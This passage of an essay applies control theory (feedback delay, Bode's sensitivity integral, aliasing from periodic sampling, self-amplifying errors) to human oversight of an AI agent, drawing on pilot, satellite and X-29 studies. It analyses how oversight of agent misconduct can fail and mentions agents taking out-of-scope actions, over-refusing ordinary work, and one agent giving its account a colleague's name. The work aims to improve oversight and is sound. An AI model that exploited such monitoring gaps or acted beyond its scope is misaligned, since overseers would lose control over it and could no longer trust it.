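| 13:51 | 4 | loosening that answers the count of almost 0 at 13:21 |
| 14:21 | 7.8 | the last of the loosening |

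The count is on target at 12:50, and the overseer stops tightening as soon as they see it. But half an hour of tightening has yet to take effect, and it takes the count down to zero, where the agent refuses everything near the edge of its task. The overseer then loosens too far in the same way. The cycle repeats about every two hours and shrinks by only about 6% from each peak to the next trough. At 14:30 the count is 7.3, whereas an overseer with k = 0.74 would have brought it to 4.3 by then.

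With k = 4, the swings would nearly double each cycle. That growth couldn't last long because the count can't fall below zero, and the agent would probably end up alternating between refusing too much and allowing too much.

An overseer would avoid the overshoot by keeping track of corrections that are decided but not yet in force. At 12:35, an overseer who knows that the tightening already under way will lower the count by 4 has no reason to order more. The ideal late overseer does this, but it requires a good estimate of what each correction will do to the agent. An overseer of an AI agent may not have such an estimate, though a thermostat engineer usually does.

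### People who control through a delay

Pilots follow the same equation, at a much faster pace. *Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior* (McRuer and Krendel, 1974) describes tests in which an instructor pilot watched an error on a screen and tried to cancel it with a stiff stick. Each time the researchers changed how the simulated vehicle responded to the stick, the pilot changed technique. Near the crossover frequency ωc, the combined response of pilot and vehicle kept nearly the same form, with a gain of ωc/ω and a delay τ. This crossover model is the cumulative overseer's loop with k equal to ωc, and McRuer and Krendel give the same thresholds for it, 1/e and π/2.

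The pilot's delay was 0.14 seconds when the stick set the vehicle's speed and 0.43 seconds when it set the acceleration, because the pilot then had to judge how fast the error was changing as well as how large it was. By the 1/τ rule, the longer delay lowers the highest usable crossover from about 7 radians per second to 2.3. The records for the acceleration task also show an almost regular oscillation that was not in the target's motion. These figures come from one pilot, and McRuer and Krendel estimated the delays by sliding one trace along another until they matched by eye. Still, the figures suggest that an overseer's delay on easy cases poorly predicts their delay on cases that call for anticipation.

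The crossover model also gives a quick estimate of the remaining error. If the disturbance contains all frequencies equally up to some limit ωi, well below the crossover frequency ωc, the average squared error is (ωi/ωc)²/3 times the average squared disturbance. For the cumulative overseer with a crossover of 1 radian per hour, and disturbances with periods of a day or longer, the typical error is about 15% of the typical disturbance. This percentage rises in proportion to the highest disturbance frequency, as long as that frequency stays well below crossover.

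MathWorks, which includes the model in its simulation software, warns that it is valid only near the crossover frequency and not for sudden jumps. A pilot who sees a jump can therefore respond differently from the overseer in the table above, who keeps applying the same rule.

Remote control over great distances made longer delays a practical problem. Adams (1961), in *An Investigation of the Effects of the Time Lag*, had people track a moving target through a time lag. The target's path combined four waves, the fastest at 16 cycles per minute, or one every 3.75 seconds. By the six-delay limit, someone who couldn't predict that wave would be unable to correct for it if the lag exceeded about 0.6 seconds.

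In *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, Sheridan and Ferrell (1963) measured how long people took to do a simple task with a mechanical hand that responded late. Under certain circumstances, this time appeared to be predictable from how the same task went without a delay. Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, explained that most operators coped by spontaneously adopting a "move-and-wait" strategy. They made a movement without relying on feedback, stopped until they could see its result, and then made the next one. Each wait adds roughly one τ to the task, but the delay doesn't set off the oscillation that comes from correcting continuously.

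An overseer can do the same by making one full correction and then waiting to see its effect. In the example with the jump from 4 to 8, the correction takes effect at 12:30. If it removes only three quarters of the deviation, the count falls to 5, and a second correction at 13:00 brings it to about 4.3. Corrections that are a quarter too large overshoot, but the errors shrink just as fast. In this simple case the errors keep shrinking as long as each correction is less than twice as large as it should be. The drawback is a slower response to new disturbances. If one starts just after a correction has been decided, the next decision is almost 30 minutes away and takes another 30 minutes to have an effect.

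The idea is still in use. Ji, van den Boom and colleagues (2024) supplement a human remote driver with an "act-and-wait" strategy to stabilise a vehicle whose video and commands arrive late.

Waiting helps the overseer of an AI agent less than it helped Ferrell's operators, though, because a mechanical hand stops when its operator stops, while the agent takes 180 more actions during each wait. Move-and-wait can keep an overseer from making matters worse, but it doesn't prevent the actions the agent takes before a correction arrives.

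### Why the average can still meet its target

The guarantee for late feedback in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* seems to contradict all this, since delay hardly matters to it in the long run. The setting that its controller adjusts is a level of caution, which goes up after a loss and slightly down after a safe action. Above a certain level, the agent always takes a fallback action, such as deferring to a person, which the proof assumes to be harmless. The full bound after t + 1 rounds is

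average loss ≤ target + (M + D + 1)/(t + 1)

where D is the longest delay in rounds, and M is the distance from the starting level of caution to the fallback level, measured in steps of the controller's adjustment. (A loss lies between 0 and 1.)

The proof starts from the last moment at which caution was below the fallback level. Every loss after that moment is zero. By then, the controller had counted all earlier losses except at most the latest D + 1, each of which adds at most 1. The total excess over the target is therefore at most M + D + 1, however long the run, so its contribution to the average shrinks as the run gets longer. The result holds for any sequence of situations, even one that an adversary picks.

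The guarantee allows long bursts of out-of-scope actions, because later caution can offset them in the average. The running example's target of 4 out-of-scope actions in 360 is a loss rate of 1.1%. Suppose caution starts just below the fallback level and the agent's next 180 actions are all out of scope. The controller receives the first report only after half an hour. As the reports arrive, caution rises far above the fallback level, and it takes about 44 hours of fallback actions to come back down. Over 45 hours the average is exactly on target, with 180 out-of-scope actions among 16,200. But all 180 happened in the first 30 minutes, and the agent did no useful work for most of the next two days.

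The ideal late overseer shows the same pattern. Since y(t) = d(t) − d(t − τ), each value of the disturbance is added once and subtracted half an hour later. Over a long period, everything cancels except half an hour at each end. If the disturbance always stays between −10 and 10 an hour, the average deviation over 50 hours can't exceed 0.2 an hour, though the deviation at any single moment can reach 20. Unlike the average, a burst consists mostly of fast components, where S is near 1 or above it.

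The paper's main experiment tests the calibration but not the delay, because the controller received each loss before the next decision. It used 300 software repair tasks in which the agent's most thorough patch had a 50% chance of containing a planted vulnerability. With a target of 5%, the controller let through a compromised patch in 5.0% of tasks. The agent solved 14.3% of the tasks, compared with 29.0% with no constraint and 12.0% if it always took the fallback.

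A team that cares only about the long-run average loss should put the overseer's accuracy ahead of its speed. The effect of delay on this average shrinks toward zero over many rounds. But if the overseer's reports of each loss can be wrong by up to 0.05, always in the same direction, the average can stay 0.05 above target indefinitely.

Whether the average is the right measure depends on the harm. If an agent sends unnecessary emails, 180 in one morning and none for two days may be about as bad as 4 an hour throughout. If it deletes customer records, they stay lost even if it deletes no more for two days. The paper lists extremely rare catastrophes among the cases its method suits poorly, and recommends monitoring individual actions as well.

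## Calculating what suppression costs: the Bode integral

With a delay of 30 minutes, the ideal late overseer reduces swings that take more than 3 hours and amplifies those that take between 3 hours and 1 hour, at worst doubling them. If we take the logarithm of |S| at every frequency from zero up to the hourly swing and add up the results, the reductions and amplifications cancel exactly. Bode found that almost every feedback loop has a balance of this kind, however its designer sets it up. In its standard form the theorem is

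∫₀^∞ ln|S(jω)| dω = 0

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and S(jω) is the sensitivity to a steady wave of frequency ω. ln|S| is negative where oversight reduces a swing and positive where it amplifies one. Halving a swing counts as −0.69, doubling it as +0.69, and cutting it to a tenth as −2.30. The integral adds up these values, weighting each band of frequencies by its width. In *Bode's integral theorem for discrete-time systems*, Mohtadi quotes Bode's 1945 statement that "average regeneration and degeneration over the complete frequency spectrum is zero", where regeneration means amplification and degeneration means reduction. An overseer who lowers |S| at some frequencies therefore raises it at others, which engineers call the waterbed effect.

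The theorem holds under four conditions. The loop must be linear. It must also be time-invariant, which means that the agent and the overseer respond the same way at any time. Errors must not grow by themselves, with or without oversight. (If they grew without it, the total would be above zero and amplification would outweigh reduction.) Finally, at high enough frequencies, each doubling of the frequency must cut the loop gain to a quarter or less.

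An overseer who is slower at night than during the day breaks the second condition, but a similar balance still applies. In *A Bode Sensitivity Integral for Linear Time-Periodic Systems*, Sandberg and Bernhardsson (2005) prove the formula for this, which covers linear loops that vary in a regular cycle. Nonlinear loops need separate treatment.

Slow swings contribute little to the integral because they cover a narrow range of frequencies. All swings slower than one a day fit into a band 0.26 radians per hour wide, while those with periods between half an hour and an hour fill a band 6.28 wide. An overseer who cuts all swings slower than one a day to a tenth of their size adds ln(0.1) × 0.26 = −0.60 to the total, and an amplification of only 10% across the half-hour-to-hour band would balance it. This is easy to miss on the usual charts, which plot |S| against the logarithm of frequency and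 so stretch out the slow end. Chen plots the same loop on both scales in *Essentials of Control Systems*.

### Where the zero comes from

The usual proof treats S as a function of a complex number s = σ + jω. Points on the vertical axis, where σ = 0, represent waves of constant amplitude, and points to the right of it represent waves that grow over time. The argument has four steps.

1. To the right of the axis, S is never infinite, because the loop is stable with oversight. It is never zero either, because that would require L to be infinite there, and errors would then grow by themselves without oversight. So ln S is a smooth function over the whole right-hand side.
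2. By Cauchy's theorem, the integral of such a function around any closed path is zero. Choose a path that runs up the vertical axis from −jR to jR and returns along a semicircle of radius R on the right.
3. Far from the centre L is small, so ln S = −ln(1 + L) is close to −L. If L shrinks like 1/R², its sum along a semicircle of length πR shrinks like 1/R, and it vanishes as R grows.
4. The part along the vertical axis must therefore be zero as well. The values of S at −ω and ω have equal sizes and opposite angles. The angles cancel, and what remains is twice the integral of ln|S| over the positive frequencies.

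Chen (2023), in *Proofs of Bode's Integral Theorem*, works through these steps and adds a second proof that uses little more than algebra. It applies to loops without a pure delay, and it shows more directly what feedback can't change. In such a loop, each error that isn't fed by new disturbances dies out at some rate r, like e^(−rt). For loops that are stable as the theorem requires, Chen's algebra amounts to

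∫₀^∞ ln|S| dω = (π/2) × (sum of the decay rates without feedback − sum of the decay rates with feedback)

When the loop gain falls fast enough, the two sums are always equal. Feedback can then make one error die out faster only by making another die out more slowly.

For example, suppose the cumulative overseer has k = 1 per hour and its corrections take hold gradually, at a rate of 4 per hour, instead of all at once after a delay. If we cut the loop, the overseer's running total never fades, so its decay rate is 0, and a correction under way settles at a rate of 4. When we close the loop, both rates become 2. The sum is 4 in each case, so the integral is zero. This overseer reduces swings that take more than about 4.4 hours and amplifies all faster ones, by at most about 15%.

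### Why even a short delay matters

Without any lag, the cumulative overseer escapes the waterbed effect. The loop gain is L = k/s, which only halves when the frequency doubles, so the fourth condition fails. Feedback raises the single decay rate from 0 to k, and the integral is −πk/2. The sensitivity is

|S| = ω/√(ω² + k²)

which is below 1 at every frequency. This overseer improves everything and harms nothing.

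A delay of τ changes the gain to L = (k/s)e^(−sτ). On the large semicircle of the proof, the factor e^(−sτ) is close to zero except near the two ends, so the semicircle again contributes zero. The integral therefore returns to 0 for any positive delay. Freudenberg and Looze established this in *A sensitivity tradeoff for plants with time delay* (1987), and Seron, Braslavsky and Goodwin give the full proof in *Fundamental Limitations in Filtering and Control* (1997).

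It may seem odd that a delay of one second should cost as much as a delay of one hour. The explanation lies in how widely the cost spreads. At frequencies where L is small, a delay adds about

k·sin(ωτ)/ω

to ln|S|. The integral of this expression is πk/2 whatever the delay, which is exactly what it takes to bring −πk/2 back to 0. If τ is short, the addition extends thinly over a very wide band. If τ is long, the same amount piles up in a narrow one. For an overseer with k = 1 per hour and a delay of 10 seconds, the peak of |S| is only about 1.003, which nobody would notice. With a delay of 30 minutes it is 1.59.

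The table gives the peak for three strengths of response, each with a delay of 30 minutes. The peak itself depends only on kτ.

| kτ | k, per hour | Swings reduced | Period amplified most | Peak of \|S\| | \|S\| for a 24-hour swing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | above 8.8 hours | 3.3 hours | 1.25 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 1 | above 6.1 hours | 2.7 hours | 1.59 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 2 | above 4.2 hours | 2.3 hours | 3.13 | 0.13 |

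Each doubling of k halves what is left of a daily swing. The first doubling raises the peak by about a quarter, but the second nearly doubles it. (Below a period of about an hour, |S| ripples slightly above and below 1, without end, so "reduced" in the table refers to the slow side only.)

Seron and colleagues show the same effect geometrically. Since S = 1/(1 + L), the size of S is 1 divided by the distance between L and −1. Without a delay, L lags by a quarter of a cycle, so it lies directly below zero in the complex plane and is always more than 1 away from −1. A delay rotates L clockwise, towards −1. At some frequencies this brings L within a distance of 1 from −1, so the size of S exceeds 1 and oversight amplifies disturbances.

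### How amplification appears to the overseer

Suppose that, without correction, the agent's out-of-scope actions would swing between 2 and 6 an hour, completing a cycle every 2 hours 45 minutes. The overseer with k = 1 amplifies swings of this period most, and under its oversight the count swings between 0.8 and 7.2 an hour.

If the disturbance peaks at noon, the overseer sees the high count and tightens the rules, but because of the delay and the gradual build-up, the rules are strictest at about 13:04. The burst has passed by then. The count would have fallen to 2.5 without oversight, and the strict rules push it down to 1.1. The agent now refuses ordinary work near the edge of its task, and the overseer relaxes the rules. They are loosest at about 14:26, as the next burst builds. The count would have been 5.5 without oversight, and the loose rules raise it to 6.9.

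This looks to the staff like a series of incidents, each with a sensible response. Someone tightens the rules after every burst and relaxes them after every run of complaints about refusals. A reviewer who audited the decisions one at a time would approve them all.

The overseer can't detect the problem from the count alone, because successful oversight also produces quiet hours under strict rules. The overseer has to add back the effect of the rules in force at the time, as the ideal late overseer does. If the result swings less than the observed count, oversight is amplifying the swings.

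### Moving dirt

Stein (1989) made the integral the subject of *Respect the Unstable*, the first Bode Lecture of the IEEE Control Systems Society. Gunter Stein had designed control systems at Honeywell and taught at MIT, and he thought engineers had neglected the theorem. In the printed text, Stein (2003) treats it as a conservation law, like those for energy or momentum, and proposes the name "dirt" for the conserved quantity. He compares a control designer to a ditch digger, who can move dirt from one place to another but can't get rid of it.

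Stein's second figure is a designer who steers a powerful digging machine by remote control from an office. The machine digs the ditch exactly as ordered, and the designer may never look at where the dirt went. A team is in much the same position if it tunes its review process until the weekly incident numbers look good, without checking the swings within a day.

A serious objection is that the integral runs over infinitely many frequencies, so a designer could spread the amplification too thinly to matter. Seron and colleagues grant that the theorem by itself doesn't rule this out, since a small amplification over a wide enough band can offset any reduction elsewhere.

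Stein replies that even a thin layer of amplification takes precise control to maintain. For |S| to stay just above 1 across a wide band, L must stay at an almost constant distance from −1, slightly less than 1. The overseer's response must therefore fade at high frequencies with the right size and timing at each frequency.

In the running example, cutting swings that take longer than a day to a tenth of their size contributes −0.60 to the Bode integral. To offset that with an amplification of only 1%, the overseer would need a band about 60 radians per hour wide, which extends to swings that take about 6 minutes. The overseer's corrections would have to stay in step with those swings, even though the queue makes the delay vary by tens of minutes.

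No physical loop behaves as designed at every frequency. Stein calls the frequency up to which it does the available bandwidth, Ωa. Beyond it, an engineer can count only on the loop gain falling quickly. Among the causes he lists are unknown behaviour of the machine, computers that sample at intervals, limits on power, and nonlinearity. All the useful reduction and nearly all the amplification must then fit between 0 and Ωa:

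∫₀^Ωa ln|S| dω ≈ 0

The available bandwidth comes from the equipment, so a cleverer control rule doesn't enlarge it.

Variation in the delay is one limit on Ωa in an oversight loop. If a correction arrives Δ later than planned, L is wrong by a fraction 2|sin(ωΔ/2)| of its size. If a team trusts its design only while this error is below one half, ωΔ must stay below about 0.5. When the delay can be an hour longer than planned, as happens to the slowest cases in the queue, Ωa is about 0.5 radians per hour, a period of about 12 hours. When the delay is always within 15 minutes of the plan, Ωa is about 2 radians per hour, a period of about 3 hours. The threshold of one half is a judgement, but with any threshold, cutting the variation in delay to a quarter quadruples the available bandwidth.

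### The least possible peak

A finite band sets a lower limit on the worst amplification. Suppose the overseer reduces every swing up to a frequency ω₁ by a factor of e^a, so that ln|S| = −a there. This contributes −aω₁ to the integral. The peak is lowest if the overseer spreads the cost evenly over the rest of the band, at a constant level M from ω₁ to Ωa. The two parts must cancel:

−aω₁ + (Ωa − ω₁)·ln M = 0

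ln M = a·ω₁/(Ωa − ω₁)

For a tenfold reduction, a = ln 10 = 2.30. The table gives M for three depths of reduction, along with periods that assume an available bandwidth of 2 radians per hour.

| Share of Ωa reduced | Swings reduced | M if halved | M if cut to a tenth | M if cut to a hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | above 31 hours | 1.08 | 1.29 | 1.67 |
| 25% | above 12.6 hours | 1.26 | 2.15 | 4.64 |
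| 50% | above 6.3 hours | 2 | 10 | 100 |

A tenfold reduction over a tenth of the band amplifies everything else by about 30%. Over half the band, it amplifies everything else tenfold, and over three quarters, a thousandfold. An overseer who wants to suppress more than slow drifts therefore needs a wider band, whatever the rule for corrections.

The limit can be too low or too high. It is calculated as if |S| jumped from one level to the other at ω₁, but in a real loop |S| changes gradually, so the actual peak is higher. The calculation also leaves out the gain that remains above Ωa, which can lower the peak. Seron and colleagues derive a version that includes this gain. If the loop gain is a tenth at Ωa and falls to a quarter of its value with each further doubling of frequency, the least peaks for a tenfold reduction become 1.1, 1.8 and 7.4 instead of 1.3, 2.2 and 10. The remaining gain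 can thus remove about two thirds of the amplification above 1 when the reduction covers a tenth of the band, but less than a third when it covers half.

### Reviewing at fixed intervals

Many overseers read the log at fixed intervals and leave each correction in force until the next reading. Their loop has no room at all for a thin layer. With readings a time h apart, the fastest swing that the readings can show goes up at one and down at the next. Its period is 2h and its frequency π/h, half the review rate. Engineers call this the Nyquist frequency. Bode's theorem then becomes

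∫₀^(π/h) ln|S| dω = 0

where S compares the deviations at the moments of reading.

This form holds no matter how fast the gain falls, as long as a correction decided at one reading can't affect that same reading. Mohtadi explains that holding a correction constant between readings acts like an extra delay of h/2, which is enough to bring the waterbed effect back.

Suppose an overseer reads the log every 30 minutes and each time fully corrects the deviation found. At the readings, |S| is the same as for the ideal late overseer with a 30-minute delay. The band ends at 6.28 radians per hour, and the overseer reduces swings in its lowest third and amplifies those in the other two thirds.

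An overseer who instead removes half the deviation at each reading amplifies no swing by more than a factor of 1.33, but reduces only swings with periods longer than about 4.3 hours. The fraction of a daily swing that remains also doubles, from 0.13 to 0.26.

More frequent readings widen the band. The formula for the least peak still holds, with π/h in place of Ωa. If n is the number of readings in one cycle of the fastest swing that the overseer wants to cut to a tenth, the formula becomes

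M = 10^(2/(n − 2))

With 4 readings per cycle, the peak is at least 10. With 6 it is 3.2, with 10 it is 1.8, and with 18 it is 1.33. With 48, or one reading every half hour for a daily swing, it is 1.1. Mohtadi puts the point of diminishing returns at about 18 readings per cycle, and also compares sampling rates on controllers designed for three simple mathematical models.

Stein's figures for flight computers support the same conclusion. A computer that samples 80 times a second passes signals faithfully only up to 30 or 40 radians per second, or two to three samples per radian (13 to 19 per cycle). At that ratio, readings taken every half hour faithfully capture only swings with periods of at least about 6 to 9 hours, far longer than the Nyquist limit of 1 hour.

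Swings faster than the Nyquist frequency show up in the readings as slower ones, an effect called aliasing. In a film, for example, a wheel can seem to turn slowly backwards because it makes almost a full turn between frames.

Suppose a thousand copies of the agent work in step, enough for one minute of activity to give a usable rate per agent. They start a new batch of tasks every 32 minutes, and over each batch the rate swings between 2 and 6 out-of-scope actions per agent per hour. The overseer samples the last minute of activity every 30 minutes. If the first sample falls on a peak, the next comes 2 minutes before a peak, the one after that 4 minutes before, and so on, with the pattern repeating every 16 samples. Because of aliasing, the overseer sees a smooth swing with a period of 8 hours, when the real period is 32 minutes.

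The overseer who applies full corrections will now try to cancel this swing and will appear to succeed, because the readings will stay within about 0.8 of the target of 4. But the agent's conduct gets worse, because the corrections leave the real 32-minute swing unchanged and add a slow swing of the same size. Between readings, the true rate now ranges from 0 to 8 instead of from 2 to 6. Seron and colleagues caution in general terms that a model built only on the sampled moments doesn't show what happens between them.

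An overseer can avoid most of this by counting every action since the last reading instead of taking a brief sample. In the example, averaging over 30 minutes shrinks the false swing to about 7% of its former size. But it also delays the information by 15 minutes on average, and it doesn't help the overseer correct the fast swing itself.

### Satellites that point better under weaker control

Ruth, Lebsock and Dennehy, in *What's New is What's Old*, describe how designers at Orbital Sciences, a spacecraft manufacturer, used these trade-offs to tune the pointing control of two NASA satellites. The common practice was to make the control as strong as possible while keeping a reasonable margin of stability. Ruth and colleagues argue that this can make the pointing worse, because it raises |S| in the "penalty region" just above the loop's bandwidth.

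They first show the effect on a model of a reaction wheel, a spinning wheel that turns a satellite by speeding up or slowing down. At the reference setting, |S| peaks at 1.92. Halving the bandwidth lowers the peak to 1.34, and increasing it by half raises the peak to 3.29. They then fed three of the designs a mixture of slow, medium and fast disturbances, with the fast ones in the penalty region. The weakest design let the least disturbance through. The reference design did worse, even though engineers would normally accept its stability margins.

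SORCE, a satellite launched in 2003 to measure the sun's radiation, went through three tunings. The first left too little margin. The second followed common practice and barely met the pointing requirement. Most of the remaining error came from noise in the star trackers, the cameras that tell the satellite which way it faces, and that noise fell in the penalty region. The engineers couldn't raise the bandwidth enough to move the penalty region away from the noise without endangering stability, so they halved the bandwidth. Pointing improved considerably, and when Ruth and colleagues wrote, the satellite had flown with the reduced bandwidth for seven years and met all its scientific requirements.

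The designers of NuSTAR, an X-ray telescope, faced a strong disturbance that repeated about every 10 seconds, close to the frequency where |S| peaks. A stronger controller would have handled slow disturbances somewhat better but this one much worse, so they chose the weaker controller before launch.

These cases are good evidence that the trade-off matters in practice, but weaker evidence that the integral is useful as a design tool. Ruth and colleagues note that the NuSTAR team compared curves of |S| with the frequencies of the expected disturbances and didn't calculate the integral, which was only "lurking in the background". The published comparison of the SORCE tunings comes from a detailed simulation, although the satellite then flew with the resulting tuning. Satellite engineers also know their satellites far better than anyone knows an AI agent.

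The method applies to the running example if the overseer knows roughly how fast the disturbances are. The next table shows the effect of three strengths of cumulative oversight, all with a 30-minute delay, on two mixtures of a daily swing and a swing every 2.7 hours. The figures combine the two remaining swings as the square root of the sum of their squares. They leave out the constraint that a count can't fall below zero.

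| Strength k, per hour | Daily swing of 3, fast swing of 1 | Daily swing of 2, fast swing of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| no oversight | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 5.0 |

When the slow swing dominates, k = 1 is the best of the three settings and removes almost half the combined deviation. When the two swings are equal, k = 1 leaves more deviation than having no overseer, and even the gentlest setting barely helps. The delay, the reviewers and the rule for corrections are the same in both columns. To choose k, the overseer therefore needs a record of how the agent's disturbances divide between slow and fast, with readings frequent enough to tell the two apart.

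## Allowing for errors that grow by themselves

The Bode integral comes to zero only if errors die out once nothing feeds them, and some errors feed themselves. Suppose several copies of the agent in the running example share a record of past decisions and consult it on borderline cases. If the record becomes slightly lax, the next decisions follow it and make the record laxer still. Refusals can set precedents for more refusals in the same way. A deviation x from the target of 4 out-of-scope actions an hour (per agent) then grows in proportion to its own size:

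dx/dt = p·x

Here p is the growth rate, so the deviation doubles every (ln 2)/p. Such a system is unstable even without an overseer.

### When an error feeds itself

Errors grow by themselves when existing errors cause new ones. A misleading web page that causes the agent to make ten errors an hour adds errors at that rate however many there already are. An error can also last without multiplying. The agent that gave its own account a colleague's name still had only one false name at the end of its run.

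Errors that get copied may still fade. Suppose each error leads to R further errors, on average, before somebody removes it or it falls out of use. With R = 0.5, one original error produces 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ... = 2 errors in all, and with R = 0.9 it produces 10. In general, copying multiplies the number of errors that come in from outside by 1/(1 − R) as long as R is below 1. If R is above 1, the number of errors keeps growing even when no new ones come in. For example, if an error stays in use for 20 minutes on average and leads to 2.4 copies in that time, at a steady pace, then the growth rate is p = (2.4 − 1)/20 = 0.07 per minute, and the errors double about every 10 minutes.

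A log of the error count can show whether errors are growing by themselves or arriving at a steady rate, because growth multiplies the count by the same factor in every interval, while a steady inflow adds the same amount. The first few readings are rarely enough to tell, since a count that goes 1, 2, 4 looks much like one that goes 1, 2, 3. By the time the two are clearly different, the growing count has doubled several more times.

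There is little evidence on how often real agents' errors grow by themselves. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, thinks that AI misbehaviour today mostly doesn't propagate itself, but expects that to change. The 10-minute doubling time used below (p = 4.16 per hour) is an assumption that keeps the arithmetic easy. Such growth can't last, because an agent takes only 360 actions an hour and a deviation of 1 would reach that ceiling in about 85 minutes. The formulas describe the period before then, when a correction can still be small.

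### What growth adds to the Bode integral

The growth rates determine how far above zero the integral comes:

∫₀^∞ ln|S(jω)| dω = π·Σp

The sum includes the growth rate of every error in the loop that grows by itself. If an error oscillates as it grows, only its growth rate counts. Stein notes that the formula holds for every controller that keeps the loop stable.

The extra term follows from the earlier rule that feedback leaves the sum of the decay rates unchanged. Growth at rate p enters that sum as −p. But growth and decay at the same rate give responses of the same size to a steady wave, because jω − p and jω + p are equally far from zero. The integral therefore includes +p instead of −p, a difference of 2p, which gives πp when multiplied by π/2.

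S is still 1/(1 + L), but it can no longer be the deviation with oversight divided by the deviation without it, because without oversight the deviation would now grow forever. S instead gives what fraction remains of a disturbance that the agents don't copy, such as a burst of odd tasks that never enters the shared record.

With a 10-minute doubling time, πp is 13.1. By comparison, an overseer who cuts all swings slower than one a day to a tenth of their size has to offset that reduction with only 0.60 of amplification elsewhere. Suppose the available bandwidth Ωa, the range over which the loop behaves as designed, is 2 radians per hour. If the overseer spreads the amplification evenly over that range and reduces no swings, |S| is e^(13.1/2), or almost 700. To lower |S| to 2, the overseer would need enough bandwidth to cover swings as fast as one every 20 minutes, which is two doubling times.

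### Short sticks and the X-29

Stein uses this integral to explain why people can balance a long broomstick on a hand but not a short one. If all the weight is at the top of a stick of length ℓ, a tilt grows at the rate √(g/ℓ), where g is the acceleration of gravity, so a shorter stick falls faster. Stein takes a person's available bandwidth to be about 2 Hz (roughly 12.6 radians per second). If |S| is constant across that band, it is at least 2.2 for a stick of one metre, 4.1 for one of a foot (30 cm) and 12 for one of 10 cm. Stein notes that this minimum rises dramatically below a foot and a half. When |S| is that large, even slight clumsiness makes the loop unstable. By the same formula, the agents with a 10-minute doubling time and an available bandwidth of 2 radians per hour are as hard to steady as a stick 1.4 cm long.

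The X-29, a research aircraft with forward-swept wings, posed the same problem at full size. Its designers accepted instability for the sake of efficient supersonic flight, and at lower speeds the instability became much worse. A pitching error could grow at p = 6 per second, about as fast as the tilt of a one-foot stick. Stein assumed a simple shape for |S|, which rises in proportion to frequency up to Ω₁, stays at a level M up to Ωa, and is 1 beyond. The integral then becomes

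Ω₁(ln M − 1) + (Ωa − Ω₁)·ln M = πp

M = exp[(πp + Ω₁)/Ωa]

Ω₁ is roughly the frequency up to which control performs well. With Ω₁ = 3 and Ωa = 40 radians per second, M is about 1.73 (Stein gives 1.75), compared with 1.08 without the instability. A peak of 1.73 guarantees a phase margin of only 34°. The most Stein could get from a realistic version of this shape was 35°, while military specifications required 45°. Several design teams worked on the problem, but none found a controller that met the specification, and the aircraft flew under a special exemption. Stein's rule of thumb is that the available bandwidth should be at least ten times the growth rate. For an oversight loop with Ωa = 2 radians per hour, the rule requires that errors take at least 3.5 hours to double.

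The calculation had more mixed results in a later NASA study, *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, in which Grauer rebuilt six detailed models of the X-29 and its controls. In a model with a growth rate of 3.0517, the integral came to 3.0517π in each of three versions of the loop, so the theorem held to four decimal places. The value of 40 radians per second for Ωa was also appropriate for that model.

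Grauer found that the limit of 40 radians per second came from the control law and the hydraulic actuators that move the control surfaces, which respond at about 20 radians per second. Stein had attributed it to the bending of the fuselage and the sampling rate of the flight computer, but the first bending modes started at about 70 radians per second and the sampling was fast enough. The actuators and the basic control law gave an effective bandwidth of about 25 radians per second. Sensors and filters reduced it to 16, and a "lead" element, which reacts to the trend of an error as well as its size, raised it to 40. A better control law therefore extended the available bandwidth, contrary to Stein's claim that it depends only on the equipment.

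Grauer then tried the method on the X-59, an aircraft built to make a quieter sonic boom. It has the same actuators and is about half as unstable, with a growth rate of at most 3.1 per second. But its structure starts to bend at about 33 radians per second, which leaves too little room for the lead element that had helped the X-29. In simulation models of 203 flight conditions, the peaks of |S| were generally higher than the formula predicted from an available bandwidth of about 25, the figure an engineer might have inferred from the hardware. The stability margins were nevertheless acceptable when Grauer calculated them directly.

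Grauer concludes that the formula gives useful insight but is too imprecise for design work. Nobody knows the parts of an oversight loop as well as NASA knows an actuator. The formula can still show early that an oversight plan is hopeless, but a result suggesting that the plan will work deserves less trust.

### Growth during the delay

The integral limits the total amplification. A second result, which combines growth with delay, sets a minimum for the worst case. It concerns T = 1 − S, which also equals L/(1 + L). T gives the swing in the count that results if the overseer moves the target up and down, or misreads the count by the same amount in the same rhythm. Looze and Freudenberg (1991), in *Limitations of feedback properties imposed by open-loop right half plane poles*, derived an early lower bound on the peak of |T| for unstable systems. With a delay, the proof that Leong and Doyle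 (2016), in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*, give is short:

1. At s = p the loop gain L is infinite, because the deviation grows like e^(pt) without any input. Hence S(p) = 0 and T(p) = 1.
2. Every correction takes effect τ late, so T(s) = e^(−sτ)·F(s), where F contains no delay. At s = p, F must equal e^(pτ) for T to equal 1.
3. A stable function is at least as large somewhere on the vertical axis, which represents steady waves, as at any point to the right of it. (Mathematicians call this the maximum modulus principle.) So |F| reaches at least e^(pτ) for some steady wave.
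4. For steady waves the factor e^(−jωτ) has size 1, so |T| and |F| are equal. The peak of |T| is therefore at least e^(pτ).

Since p is ln 2 divided by the doubling time, e^(pτ) is 2 raised to the number of doublings within the delay. With a doubling time of 10 minutes and a delay of 30 minutes, it is 2³ = 8. At some frequency, misreadings of 1 action an hour produce swings of at least 8 actions an hour. Because S = 1 − T, some disturbance also grows at least sevenfold, however skilled the overseer. If the delay rose to 90 minutes in a busy spell, e^(pτ) would be 512.

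A deviation that the overseer sees now will be eight times as large when the correction takes effect. The correction therefore has to be eight times the observed deviation, which also multiplies any error in the observation by eight.

This leaves much less room for error in the move-and-wait strategy. Without growth, the deviation shrinks as long as each correction is less than twice the right size. With three doublings per delay, any deviation left after a correction grows eightfold before the next one, so the deviation shrinks only if each correction is within an eighth of the right size. To calculate corrections that accurately, the overseer must know that the doubling time is between about 9.5 and 10.7 minutes, and must make no other mistake.

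Leong and Doyle apply the bound to a person balancing a stick, with a typical delay of 0.3 seconds between seeing and acting. The least peak is about 2.6 for a real stick of 1.5 metres and about 6.5 for one of 37.5 cm, and the stick's weight hardly affects it. The least peak is nearly six times as high for someone who looks a third of the way up the stick as for someone who looks two thirds of the way up or higher. This is because a point low on the stick can appear to stand still while the stick swings. An overseer who tracks an indicator that barely moves while the deviation grows would face a similar loss in addition to the delay.

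### Where proportional correction stops working

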